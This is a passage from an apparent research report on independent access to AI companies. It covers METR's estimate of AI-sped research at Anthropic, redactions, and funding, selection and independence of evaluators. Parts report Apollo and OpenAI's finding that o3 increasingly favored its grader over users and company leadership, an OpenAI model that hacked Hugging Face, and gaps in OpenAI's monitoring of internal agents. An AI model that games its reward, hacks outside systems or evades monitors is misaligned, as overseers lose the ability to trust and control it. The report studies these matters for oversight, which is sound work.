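The 1.4 figure is also hard to interpret. To explain it, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

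The benchmark data alone therefore can't establish a doubling, and much of the other evidence came from Anthropic's staff. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but were now trying far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

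A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company if much of the work can't go any faster, such as waiting for a training run. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ 12)

The result is 2 when *f* is about 55 percent. At that value, staff could be right about their own speed even though the company's research would only double its pace. People are also known to overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

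METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

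Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI largely on its own, less than a year away. METR's estimate only weakly supports such a precise date because it applies to well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and progress on those may not carry over to deciding which research is worth doing. Even so, a doubling would be a large change, and METR's lower figure of 1.3 would still matter if it continued.

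### What METR saw and readers could not

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

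A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions, and White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

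Anthropic's agreement is only modest confirmation. A company has little reason to deny that its research is speeding up, and the finding also supports Amodei's public call for the industry to slow down. A separate analysis by a second group with the same access, done without seeing METR's answer, would be more reassuring. That group would have to follow the same confidentiality rules, but it could at least report whether its estimate was closer to 1.3 or 3.

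METR also worked entirely from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR had information about the models but almost no access to the models themselves. The assessment is still a clear example in favor of Casper and colleagues' untested claim that internal documents and test results improve audits, because prompting a public model could not have revealed when Anthropic's staff began using an unreleased one.

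### The private and public versions of a risk report

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

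METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report's wording, "less than two", was consistent with that figure, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

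This is in some ways a stronger result than the estimate of 2, because it depends only on comparing two versions of a document, not on how one fits a trend to benchmark scores. An outsider without the private version could have suspected that the public wording was too cautious, but could not have shown it. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version.

### Apollo and OpenAI's study of models that favor their grader

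The July 2026 study by Apollo and OpenAI needed access to the models themselves. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does. Developers hope the model will learn to do what users and the company want, but it could instead learn to do whatever earns a high score. The two look the same as long as the grader is right.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow their grader's preferences or those of their users and developers when the two conflict. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. According to Apollo, as reinforcement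 learning progresses, models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

A test of the finished model could have found that it favored its grader, but the researchers needed several snapshots from the same training run to show that preference growing. They also had to train new beliefs into each snapshot, and OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning to new customers, even for its public models.

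Outsiders could try the same method on an open model whose developer has published its intermediate checkpoints. This would be a useful check because the study followed one run of one model, and the pattern may be weaker or stronger in others. But outsiders couldn't use this check to answer the question for OpenAI's own training.

The study was a collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, which made the model, so it differed a little from an outside audit. OpenAI's researchers contributed knowledge that Apollo would have struggled to get on its own, but they also helped shape the research. Apollo's new pilot gives it a chance to study similar questions more independently, since it will publish its own reports on whether training encourages subversion.

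The method may also help explain the attack on Hugging Face. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes training the model to believe that hacking an outside company would lead to an investigation and possibly the model's deletion, then checking whether it would still hack one. Another proposed experiment would teach the model that one action earns a reward and another gets it deployed. Anyone running these experiments on the model responsible would need OpenAI's permission.

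In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers with access to OpenAI had found gaps in the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and OpenAI changed its monitoring practice in response.

### How often access leads nowhere

A case report can show that a finding was possible. For example, METR discovered a misleading sentence in a risk report, which shows that outsiders with privileged access can learn something a company hasn't already told the public. But a case report isn't enough to estimate what the next assessment will find, because nobody has a complete list of the assessments that companies hosted, refused or ended early.

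METR's list of updates is a partial substitute. Between October 2025 and November 5, 2026, it includes ten reviews or tests of a particular company's models, safety reports or monitoring, seven on Anthropic and three on OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the joint exercise in May, but the list has no separate assessment of either, and it has nothing on xAI or the Chinese developers. Most of the published problems therefore come from the companies that have given evaluators the most access, which could make those companies look less safe than companies that have given none.

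Some of the published cases are reassuring. Apollo concluded in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The value of an assessment that found nothing is harder to judge, because the company may have been safe, the evaluators may have missed the problem, or the problem may have been in a system they never saw.

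The new pilots should give a clearer picture of what access companies refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. Neither list can include a system that the assessors didn't know existed, which is another reason for them to have informal contact with staff.

To measure how often embedded assessors miss problems, a company could plant some for them to find, as in the auditing experiments. For example, OpenAI could hide 20 altered transcripts, each showing a model evading its monitors, among the thousands it gives an assessor, and have a third party keep the list. If the assessor found 18 of them but no problems in the other transcripts, that would be much stronger evidence that the others were clean than if the assessor had found only three.

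## Who is selected and who is left out

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded assessors. At the other extreme, almost anyone can sign up for a public red-teaming contest. The other programs fall between these two, and many have rules about jobs, countries or research topics that exclude people before a reviewer reads their proposals.

| Program | Who may apply | Where | Who decides | Favored topics |
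|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Researchers and educators | United States | At least two reviewers, then a committee of resource providers | Safety first in early 2024, later one area of several |
| UK AI Research Resource, up to 10,000 GPU-hours | People whose work contract outlasts the project | United Kingdom | Program staff, partly by lottery | Government missions and industrial strategy |
| UK AI Research Resource, 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Academics at lecturer level or above; companies and public bodies | United Kingdom | Other applicants score; officials allocate, partly by lottery | AI for science |
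| Center for AI Safety cluster | Since 2025, only holders of a Schmidt Sciences safety grant | Listed users in five countries | The center, after Schmidt Sciences has chosen its grantees | Machine learning safety |
| Alignment Project (closed) | Employees of universities, nonprofits and some companies | Any country, after checks | Institute researchers shortlist; a panel and board choose | Alignment and control |
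| OpenAI credits | People at research organizations and nonprofits | Countries where OpenAI sells its API | OpenAI | Eight areas, from alignment to economics |
| Anthropic credits | Outside researchers | Unclear | Anthropic | AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Python programmers free for four months | US, UK or Canada, with the right to work there | Constellation runs applications and interviews | Projects that mentors propose |
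| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | People from many fields, with references | Remote work allowed | OpenAI | Evaluation, robustness, oversight of agents, severe misuse |
| Public contests | Almost anyone | Mostly online | Automatic scoring or a jury | Failures the organizer wants to find |
| Embedded assessments | Groups the company picks | Often on the company's premises | The company | Questions agreed with the company |

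### What is known about recipients

The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, but the 60 projects it funded came from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Chance explains some of this gap, because only about 7.5 percent of applications succeeded. If the funders had picked winners at random, a country that sent two applications would have had an 86 percent chance of getting nothing, and a country that sent ten would have had a 46 percent chance. Application counts for each country would show whether chance could explain the whole gap.

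Where funders are based may also affect who is selected. Two of the four Canadian researchers chosen work at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and Amii (2026) says their money came from a Canadian research program within the coalition. Researchers in countries without a funder may have had a harder time. In Germany, three principal investigators won two years of funding to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. The grant pays for five full-time researchers, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

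When the NAIRR Pilot announced its first 35 projects, the director of the National Science Foundation praised their "unbelievable span in terms of geography", as quoted in FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The twelve NAIRR projects classified earlier partly support this, since nine of them were at eight universities in eight states. But all eight are large research universities, and because press offices picked the sample, it can't show whether NAIRR misses smaller colleges. The pilot promised to name the lead researcher and affiliation for every project it supported, but a list of winners can't show what share of applicants were accepted.

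The Center for AI Safety names 16 professors among the users of its cluster. Twelve work in the United States, and the others are in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and South Korea. Nine are assistant professors, so access is not limited to senior faculty, but nearly all 16 work at well-known universities.

The companies disclose less about whom they select. OpenAI's application page and FAQ for credits name no recipients and give no acceptance rate. Anthropic's calls for fellows report how many people took part but not how many applied or where they came from. For comparison, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 places for 240 applicants, or 6 percent.

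### Jobs, passports and affiliations

Eligibility rules are the easiest kind of selection to document. The Alignment Project required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization throughout the grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that PhD students could therefore join a project but not lead one, unless their university employed them. Dutch universities usually employ their doctoral students, while British ones usually don't, so the rule could admit a student in Amsterdam and exclude an equally good one in London.

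Together, these rules leave few options for someone outside the main countries. For example, a PhD student in Brazil on a scholarship who wants to study deception in language models can't use NAIRR or the British machines. She couldn't have led an Alignment Project grant, and access to the Center for AI Safety's cluster now requires a Schmidt Sciences grant. Anthropic required fellows in its cohorts starting in May and July 2026 to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and did not sponsor visas. She could still apply for $1,000 in OpenAI credits, enter contests, and perhaps join OpenAI's fellowship remotely.

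OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires an active affiliation, so researchers with no institution can't get the credits. Recipients who change universities must apply again because the credits don't move with them. The Alignment Project, by contrast, said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organization that could receive the money.

Small nonprofits face another obstacle in Britain. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, limited free computing to 70 percent of total project costs for small organizations doing feasibility studies or industrial research, but exempted universities. The smallest award, 50,000 GPU-hours, is worth about $196,000 at the November rental price of an H100, so a small nonprofit would have had to contribute about $84,000 of its own. The government may value the hours differently, but an evaluation group with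 three employees would struggle to raise close to that amount.

### How reviewers choose people

Several programs judge applicants partly by what they have already done. NAIRR's first call asked applicants which computing systems their team had recently used and at what scale. The British call scored "previous use of GPU compute" and evidence that the research couldn't progress without more compute. These questions are reasonable, but they favor researchers who have already had access to compute.

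The Alignment Project scored applications on five criteria, including the team's capacity, and an application had to pass all five. It accepted career changers in principle but warned that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Training was not an eligible cost.

In that program, researchers at the institute assessed the short first-stage proposals, and an independent panel saw only the 101 that reached the second stage. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came before the panel was involved. The timetable allowed only eight days between the deadline and the first results. Although some applications arrived earlier and some were ineligible, reviewers working at that speed probably relied heavily on familiar names and institutions. Nobody can check this without the rejected applications, and unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback.

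Very short applications may have the same effect. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* asks for a one-page summary and everyone's CV, and the company promised to review proposals within a week of the September deadline. This saves applicants a lot of work, but the CVs probably count for more when reviewers have only one page on the project.

Anthropic's fellowship relies less on credentials. Anthropic says fellows don't need a PhD, papers or machine learning experience, and that people from physics and other fields have done well. Applicants take technical assessments and interviews, which let people without a famous supervisor show their ability. The process also includes a reference check, which helps people who already know someone in the field. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, manages Anthropic's applications. It also handles questions from applicants to OpenAI's fellowship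 and hosts some of its fellows, so one organization is involved in both main company routes for newcomers.

The large British awards use an unusual method, distributed peer review. Each applicant scores up to five proposals from a different pool, so the scores can't affect the applicant's own ranking. This spreads the reviewing work, but a safety researcher who applies to a call about science may well be judged by specialists in fusion and drug design who have no particular reason to care about AI deception.

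### How priorities change the research

That call had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Reviewers scored each proposal partly on how well it fit them. Suppose two teams each want 60,000 GPU-hours to train sparse autoencoders, which pick out features inside a model. One team will study a protein model to learn which features predict harmful mutations. The other will study an open-weight chatbot to learn which features are active when it deceives a user.

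The two studies could have the same method, cost and quality of staff, but the first fits the medical research priority and the second fits none of the priorities as written. The second team could describe its work as a new software tool for AI-driven science, which the call included, but it would then have an incentive to build the tool and drop the deception study.

The team could also apply for a small award. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists resistance to adversarial attacks and clear explanations of AI decisions among its example topics. The award would provide a sixth of the hours the team needs, and the team would have to explain how its study serves the government's missions, industrial strategy or another policy priority. An earlier route for mid-sized awards, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, asked for projects that "expand AI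 capabilities", which is close to the opposite of what many safety researchers want to do.

Even a safety program can have broad priorities. OpenAI lists 22 example questions for its credits. Only three are about alignment or misuse, while seven are about how models generalize or handle images, audio and video, and answers to some of those would directly help OpenAI build better products. These are only examples, so a proposal on deception could still do well. But OpenAI doesn't publish its awards alongside the list, so nobody outside the company can compare the two.

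The Alignment Project steered researchers away from fashionable subjects. UK AISI wrote that it chose to focus on areas it thought the safety community underrated, and the grant to two economists fits that aim. This is a good use of a funder's power if the funder is right about what the field has missed. Staff have even more influence over topics in Anthropic's fellowship, where mentors propose the projects.

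The priorities are documented, but their effect on research is mostly inferred. A funder could test it by sending the same proposals to two groups of reviewers, one with the priority list and one without, and comparing the rankings. For NAIRR, a rougher test would be to use the published abstracts to compare the share of safety projects before and after safety lost its first place among the priorities. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists a later version of the priorities, which includes AI safety alongside cancer, farming, manufacturing and climate.

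### People who never apply

Application records omit people who decided not to apply. The closest direct evidence comes from academics who told Bucknall and Trager that model access affected their choice of projects. However, those academics were adjusting to what an API allowed rather than guessing what a reviewer might like.

Fear of losing an account could also keep people from proposing certain work. OpenAI's FAQ advises researchers to appeal if they think the company banned them because of their research. The suspensions Harrington and Vermeulen found show that the risk is real. A student who wants to test dangerous prompts might reasonably choose a milder topic, but neither source has data on how many do.

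The effort of applying matters too, especially for small awards. An application that takes half a day costs $400 of a researcher's time at the $800 daily rate assumed earlier, so a $1,000 credit award is worth seeking only if the chance of success is above 40 percent. For a student who values the same half day at $75, the threshold is 7.5 percent. Small awards may therefore discourage well-paid researchers and leave more for students, which is what OpenAI wants. An older OpenAI form said the company would contact only successful applicants, so applicants couldn't easily learn their chances.

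Others may not apply because they lack confidence or technical help. In its advertisement for fellows, Anthropic notes that people from underrepresented groups are more likely to doubt their own candidacy, and urges them to apply anyway. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* argues that many mid- and lower-tier research universities lack the technical staff to use AI computing even when it is free. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source measures how many safety researchers don't apply for these reasons. Programs with online portals could get a first estimate by asking people who started an application but never submitted it why they stopped.

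### Whether the reasons for selecting explain the results

The simplest reason programs reject applicants is that they have limited money and compute. Funding all 800 applications to the Alignment Project at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost £360 million. The British open access call had 8 million GPU-hours, enough for only five projects of the maximum size. Scarcity explains how many applicants a program rejects, but not which ones. It is also a weaker reason to refuse API credits, which usually cost the company that issues them less than their face value.

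Security and misuse risks justify strict selection for some kinds of access. Gray Swan's private contests use models without their normal safeguards, so vetting participants makes sense. An embedded assessor may see trade secrets that would help a competitor, or methods that would help someone evade a company's monitoring. NAIRR asked for team members' citizenship because some of its machines were at restricted federal sites. OpenAI's credits, by contrast, work only on models that are already public, so rejecting an applicant does not prevent anyone from using a dangerous model. Checking identities does help prevent fraud, which is the reason OpenAI gives.

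Compute programs have good reason to require expertise, since a team could waste 100,000 GPU-hours on a badly designed experiment, but they have less reason to require a particular job title. Anthropic's fellows program doesn't require a PhD or earlier papers, and most of its fellows have published work from the program. They had mentors and passed difficult tests, so their success doesn't show that any newcomer would succeed, but it does suggest that a test of skill can replace some of the usual credentials.

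None of these reasons explains the national restrictions very well. The Brazilian student is excluded from the British machines because the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires projects to take place in Britain and aim to benefit it, not because she is dangerous or unskilled. This is a normal condition for public money. But the benefits of AI safety research cross borders easily, so each government has a reason to fund less of it than the world needs, and to spend that funding at home.

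Some rules favor people whom other rules leave out. OpenAI is especially interested in early-stage researchers with little money. The US government has paid for outreach to colleges that use less AI computing. NSF's *NAIRR Pilot Expansion* provides $300,000 to work with minority-serving institutions, and a matching NSF award provides $283,089 for historically Black colleges. Both awards are mainly for teaching, so they may take years to lead to any safety research.

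The British small-award route gives priority to first-time users and decides some close cases by lottery, as the large awards do. A lottery limits how far reviewers can favor people they know. Its losers are also a better comparison group than applicants who narrowly missed a grant, because only chance separates them from the winners. UKRI could follow both groups to estimate what the free computing added. It would learn little about the effect on safety research, however, unless more safety researchers reached the lottery.

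## How independent the research is from its providers

A group that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on the company, even if nobody there ever asks it to. Suppose the group values future access at *V*. Its chance of renewal is *p* if its findings are harmless and falls to *q* if they are damaging. Then:

cost of publishing a damaging finding = (*p* − *q*) × *V*

As a hypothetical example, an evaluator might value another year of access to a company at $500,000, counting the papers, donations and retained staff it would bring. It might put its chance of renewal at 90 percent after a mild report and 60 percent after a damaging one. Publishing the damaging report would then cost it $150,000 on average. If access could be renewed every year, with a 90 percent chance each time, future access would be worth $5 million and the average cost would rise to $1.5 million.

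This can work even if the company threatens no one, because the evaluator acts on its own guesses about *p* and *q*, which may well be wrong.

The incentive also affects which questions evaluators ask. If a question has a one in five chance of producing a damaging answer, asking it costs the evaluator $30,000 on average, even if only one renewal is at stake. The evaluator may therefore prefer a duller question.

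Criticism also has benefits, because an evaluator that never finds fault is no use to the public and not much use to a company that wants to be believed. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and by October METR had a team working inside the company. That suggests the drop from *p* to *q* is small at Anthropic, though one relationship is weak evidence.

The formula also helps compare subsidies. A researcher with $1,000 in OpenAI credits has little future access to lose, because the credits can't be renewed. An Anthropic fellow may have a future job at stake, since over a third of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on the pilot while it still needs OpenAI's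 agreement on the fuller assessment.

### Publishing with free credits

Ordinary API users have a lot of freedom to publish. Under its sharing and publication policy, OpenAI has long welcomed research on its API, including research on weaknesses, and has invited advance notice without requiring it. A student with a small credit award can publish with fewer restrictions than an embedded assessor, but sees much less.

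The companies' terms of use matter more than their publication policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both bar customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. It is unclear whether this covers a researcher who trains a small model on ChatGPT's answers to see which undesirable behaviors it picks up. A cautious university lawyer might block such a project without the company ever hearing about it.

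Account suspension is the more immediate danger, and Harrington and Vermeulen found it at most of the developers they studied. A suspension halfway through a study can ruin it, because the model may have changed by the time the researcher regains access. OpenAI lets researchers appeal its suspensions, but it also decides the appeals.

### Who pays the embedded assessors

Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and temporary workspace. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and compute credits. Both groups still have something to lose, because access matters more to them than a fee would.

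By contrast, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while arguing that the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic says it is paying directly because no settled system for either exists yet.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

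The evaluation fees are probably a smaller threat to Accenture's independence than its business helping other companies adopt Claude. Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue, which was around $70 billion in fiscal 2025. But a report that Claude is dangerous would hurt Accenture's sales of Claude-related services. In October, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much of its business comes from Claude.

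Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor that a client might one day buy has far more at stake than next year's access.

### What the companies can remove

The published terms give the companies quite different powers over what assessors write.

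| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of public reports | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
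| METR at Anthropic, study of research speed | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on the removed material |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | What it thinks of the redactions, without revealing their content |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unsettled when announced | Unsettled when announced |

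The terms for METR's embedded team look best. In the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic as giving up any veto over publication. Anthropic can redact material including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, but METR can publicly say that a redaction was unjustified.

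METR had accepted a much broader redaction right for the earlier study of research speed. It is hard to tell whether the narrower terms would have preserved the evidence that Anthropic removed, because a detail that would help a competitor train models faster could count as architecture or fall outside the listed categories.

Even under the same broad terms, METR disputed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could remove facts that METR relied on, but it couldn't make METR agree.

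OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models is the one most likely to hide something important. Transluce will test at least one such model but can publish results only on models that OpenAI has released. One reason to put assessors inside companies is that an unreleased model could do harm there, and this rule keeps the results on such models private. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over OpenAI should at least see them.

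Apollo faces an additional restriction. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could report the gap if it found it in the logs. If Apollo had no logs and OpenAI wouldn't attest, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but probably not what it was.

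OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could describe a harsh public critic as a confidentiality risk, and Transluce might nominate someone milder to avoid the argument. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly.

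Apollo Research has the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". It used that right less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, when it said OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo's disclosure is good evidence that it is willing to criticize its host in public, but it doesn't give Apollo the missing access.

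### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need employees who will talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 8, the three published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight bodies.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It did not publicly specify what they had shared.

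The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was part of his job and that he got no further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) adds that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes all three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

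Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he wasn't supposed to. Without the messages or the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule, punished people it found inconvenient, or both.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An OpenAI engineer who reads about Korbak now has to wonder which remarks to METR are safe. The engineer's *V* is a salary and possibly a lot of stock, so even a small rise in the chance of dismissal gives them a strong reason to say less. If OpenAI was justified, it could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors.

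### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors who depend on their clients took place in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

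They worked with 473 plants over two years and left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had another team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent really did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The better audits also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

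This is strong evidence that good intentions aren't enough when the client picks and pays the auditor. But it can't separate the effects of each change, because Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. A pool that pays AI evaluators while the companies still choose them would copy only part of the Gujarat reform.

The checking would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can put another probe in a chimney and compare the readings, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. A second evaluator might disagree with the first in good faith, and nobody would know which of them was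 wrong.

Gujarat also had enough interchangeable auditors to assign at random, whereas only a handful of groups can examine a frontier training run. Random assignment would be easier for standard jobs such as jailbreak testing, because many teams can do them. The financial pressures also differ, because Transluce takes no fee and depends on its reputation for honesty. The 80 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of how much AI audits would improve.

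### Industry-funded drug studies

Medicine has the most data on whether research findings vary with who funds them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95 percent interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

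Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. This is the most worrying part for AI, because it suggests that a reader can check a study's methods, find nothing wrong and still get a slanted picture. A drug company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, or with one given at an unhelpful dose. An AI company could likewise offer evaluators a model it expects to do well, or ask them about a risk it has already fixed.

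Lundh and colleagues found an association in existing studies. They didn't assign funding at random, so the association may arise because companies put more money into better drugs. Drug sponsors also often run the study themselves, which makes those studies more like a company's own safety report than like Apollo's pilot. The direction of the bias probably carries over to AI evaluation, but I wouldn't use the 1.27 figure there.

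### The Facebook election studies

The nearest precedent for embedded assessment is the set of studies that Meta and outside academics did on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Meta provided access that academics normally don't get, including experiments that changed what users saw. The outside academics took no payment from Meta, had the final say over what the papers concluded, and registered their plans beforehand.

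Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He reported in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he thought the project should not be a model for future collaborations because the academics' independence depended on Meta's permission. Meta staff handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for things they knew existed.

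A later dispute shows how this can go wrong without anyone breaking an agreement. One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed during the study period, which reduced the misinformation users saw. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a version of the usual feed that had less misinformation than normal. The academics could have done everything right and still produced a result that readers would wrongly apply to normal times.

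Nearly all of this also applies to OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI chooses which models, transcripts and employees they can see, and it could tighten its monitoring while they are on site. Apollo's list of questions it couldn't assess only partly answers Wagner, because researchers can list only the gaps they know about. To list the change at Facebook, the academics would have needed to know about it, and nobody had told them to look for it.

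### What is known about funding in AI research

The direct evidence on AI is mostly about who gets money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, examined faculty at four prominent universities. More than half of the tenure-track AI faculty who disclosed their funding had received some kind of support from large technology companies.

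This shows that the ties are common. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether funded professors reached conclusions more favorable to the companies than unfunded professors did, and a simple comparison would be hard to interpret because companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them.

Researchers could separate the two with an experiment that gives many evaluators the same transcripts of a model's behavior and asks how serious the problems are. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the developer will read their report before deciding whom to invite back. Any difference between the halves would be due to the renewal incentive. If half of the reports were favorable without the incentive, the experiment would need about 200 reports from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Lundh's. Fellows and graduate students could write that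 many, but embedded assessors, whose behavior matters most, could not.

### Shared funders and personal ties

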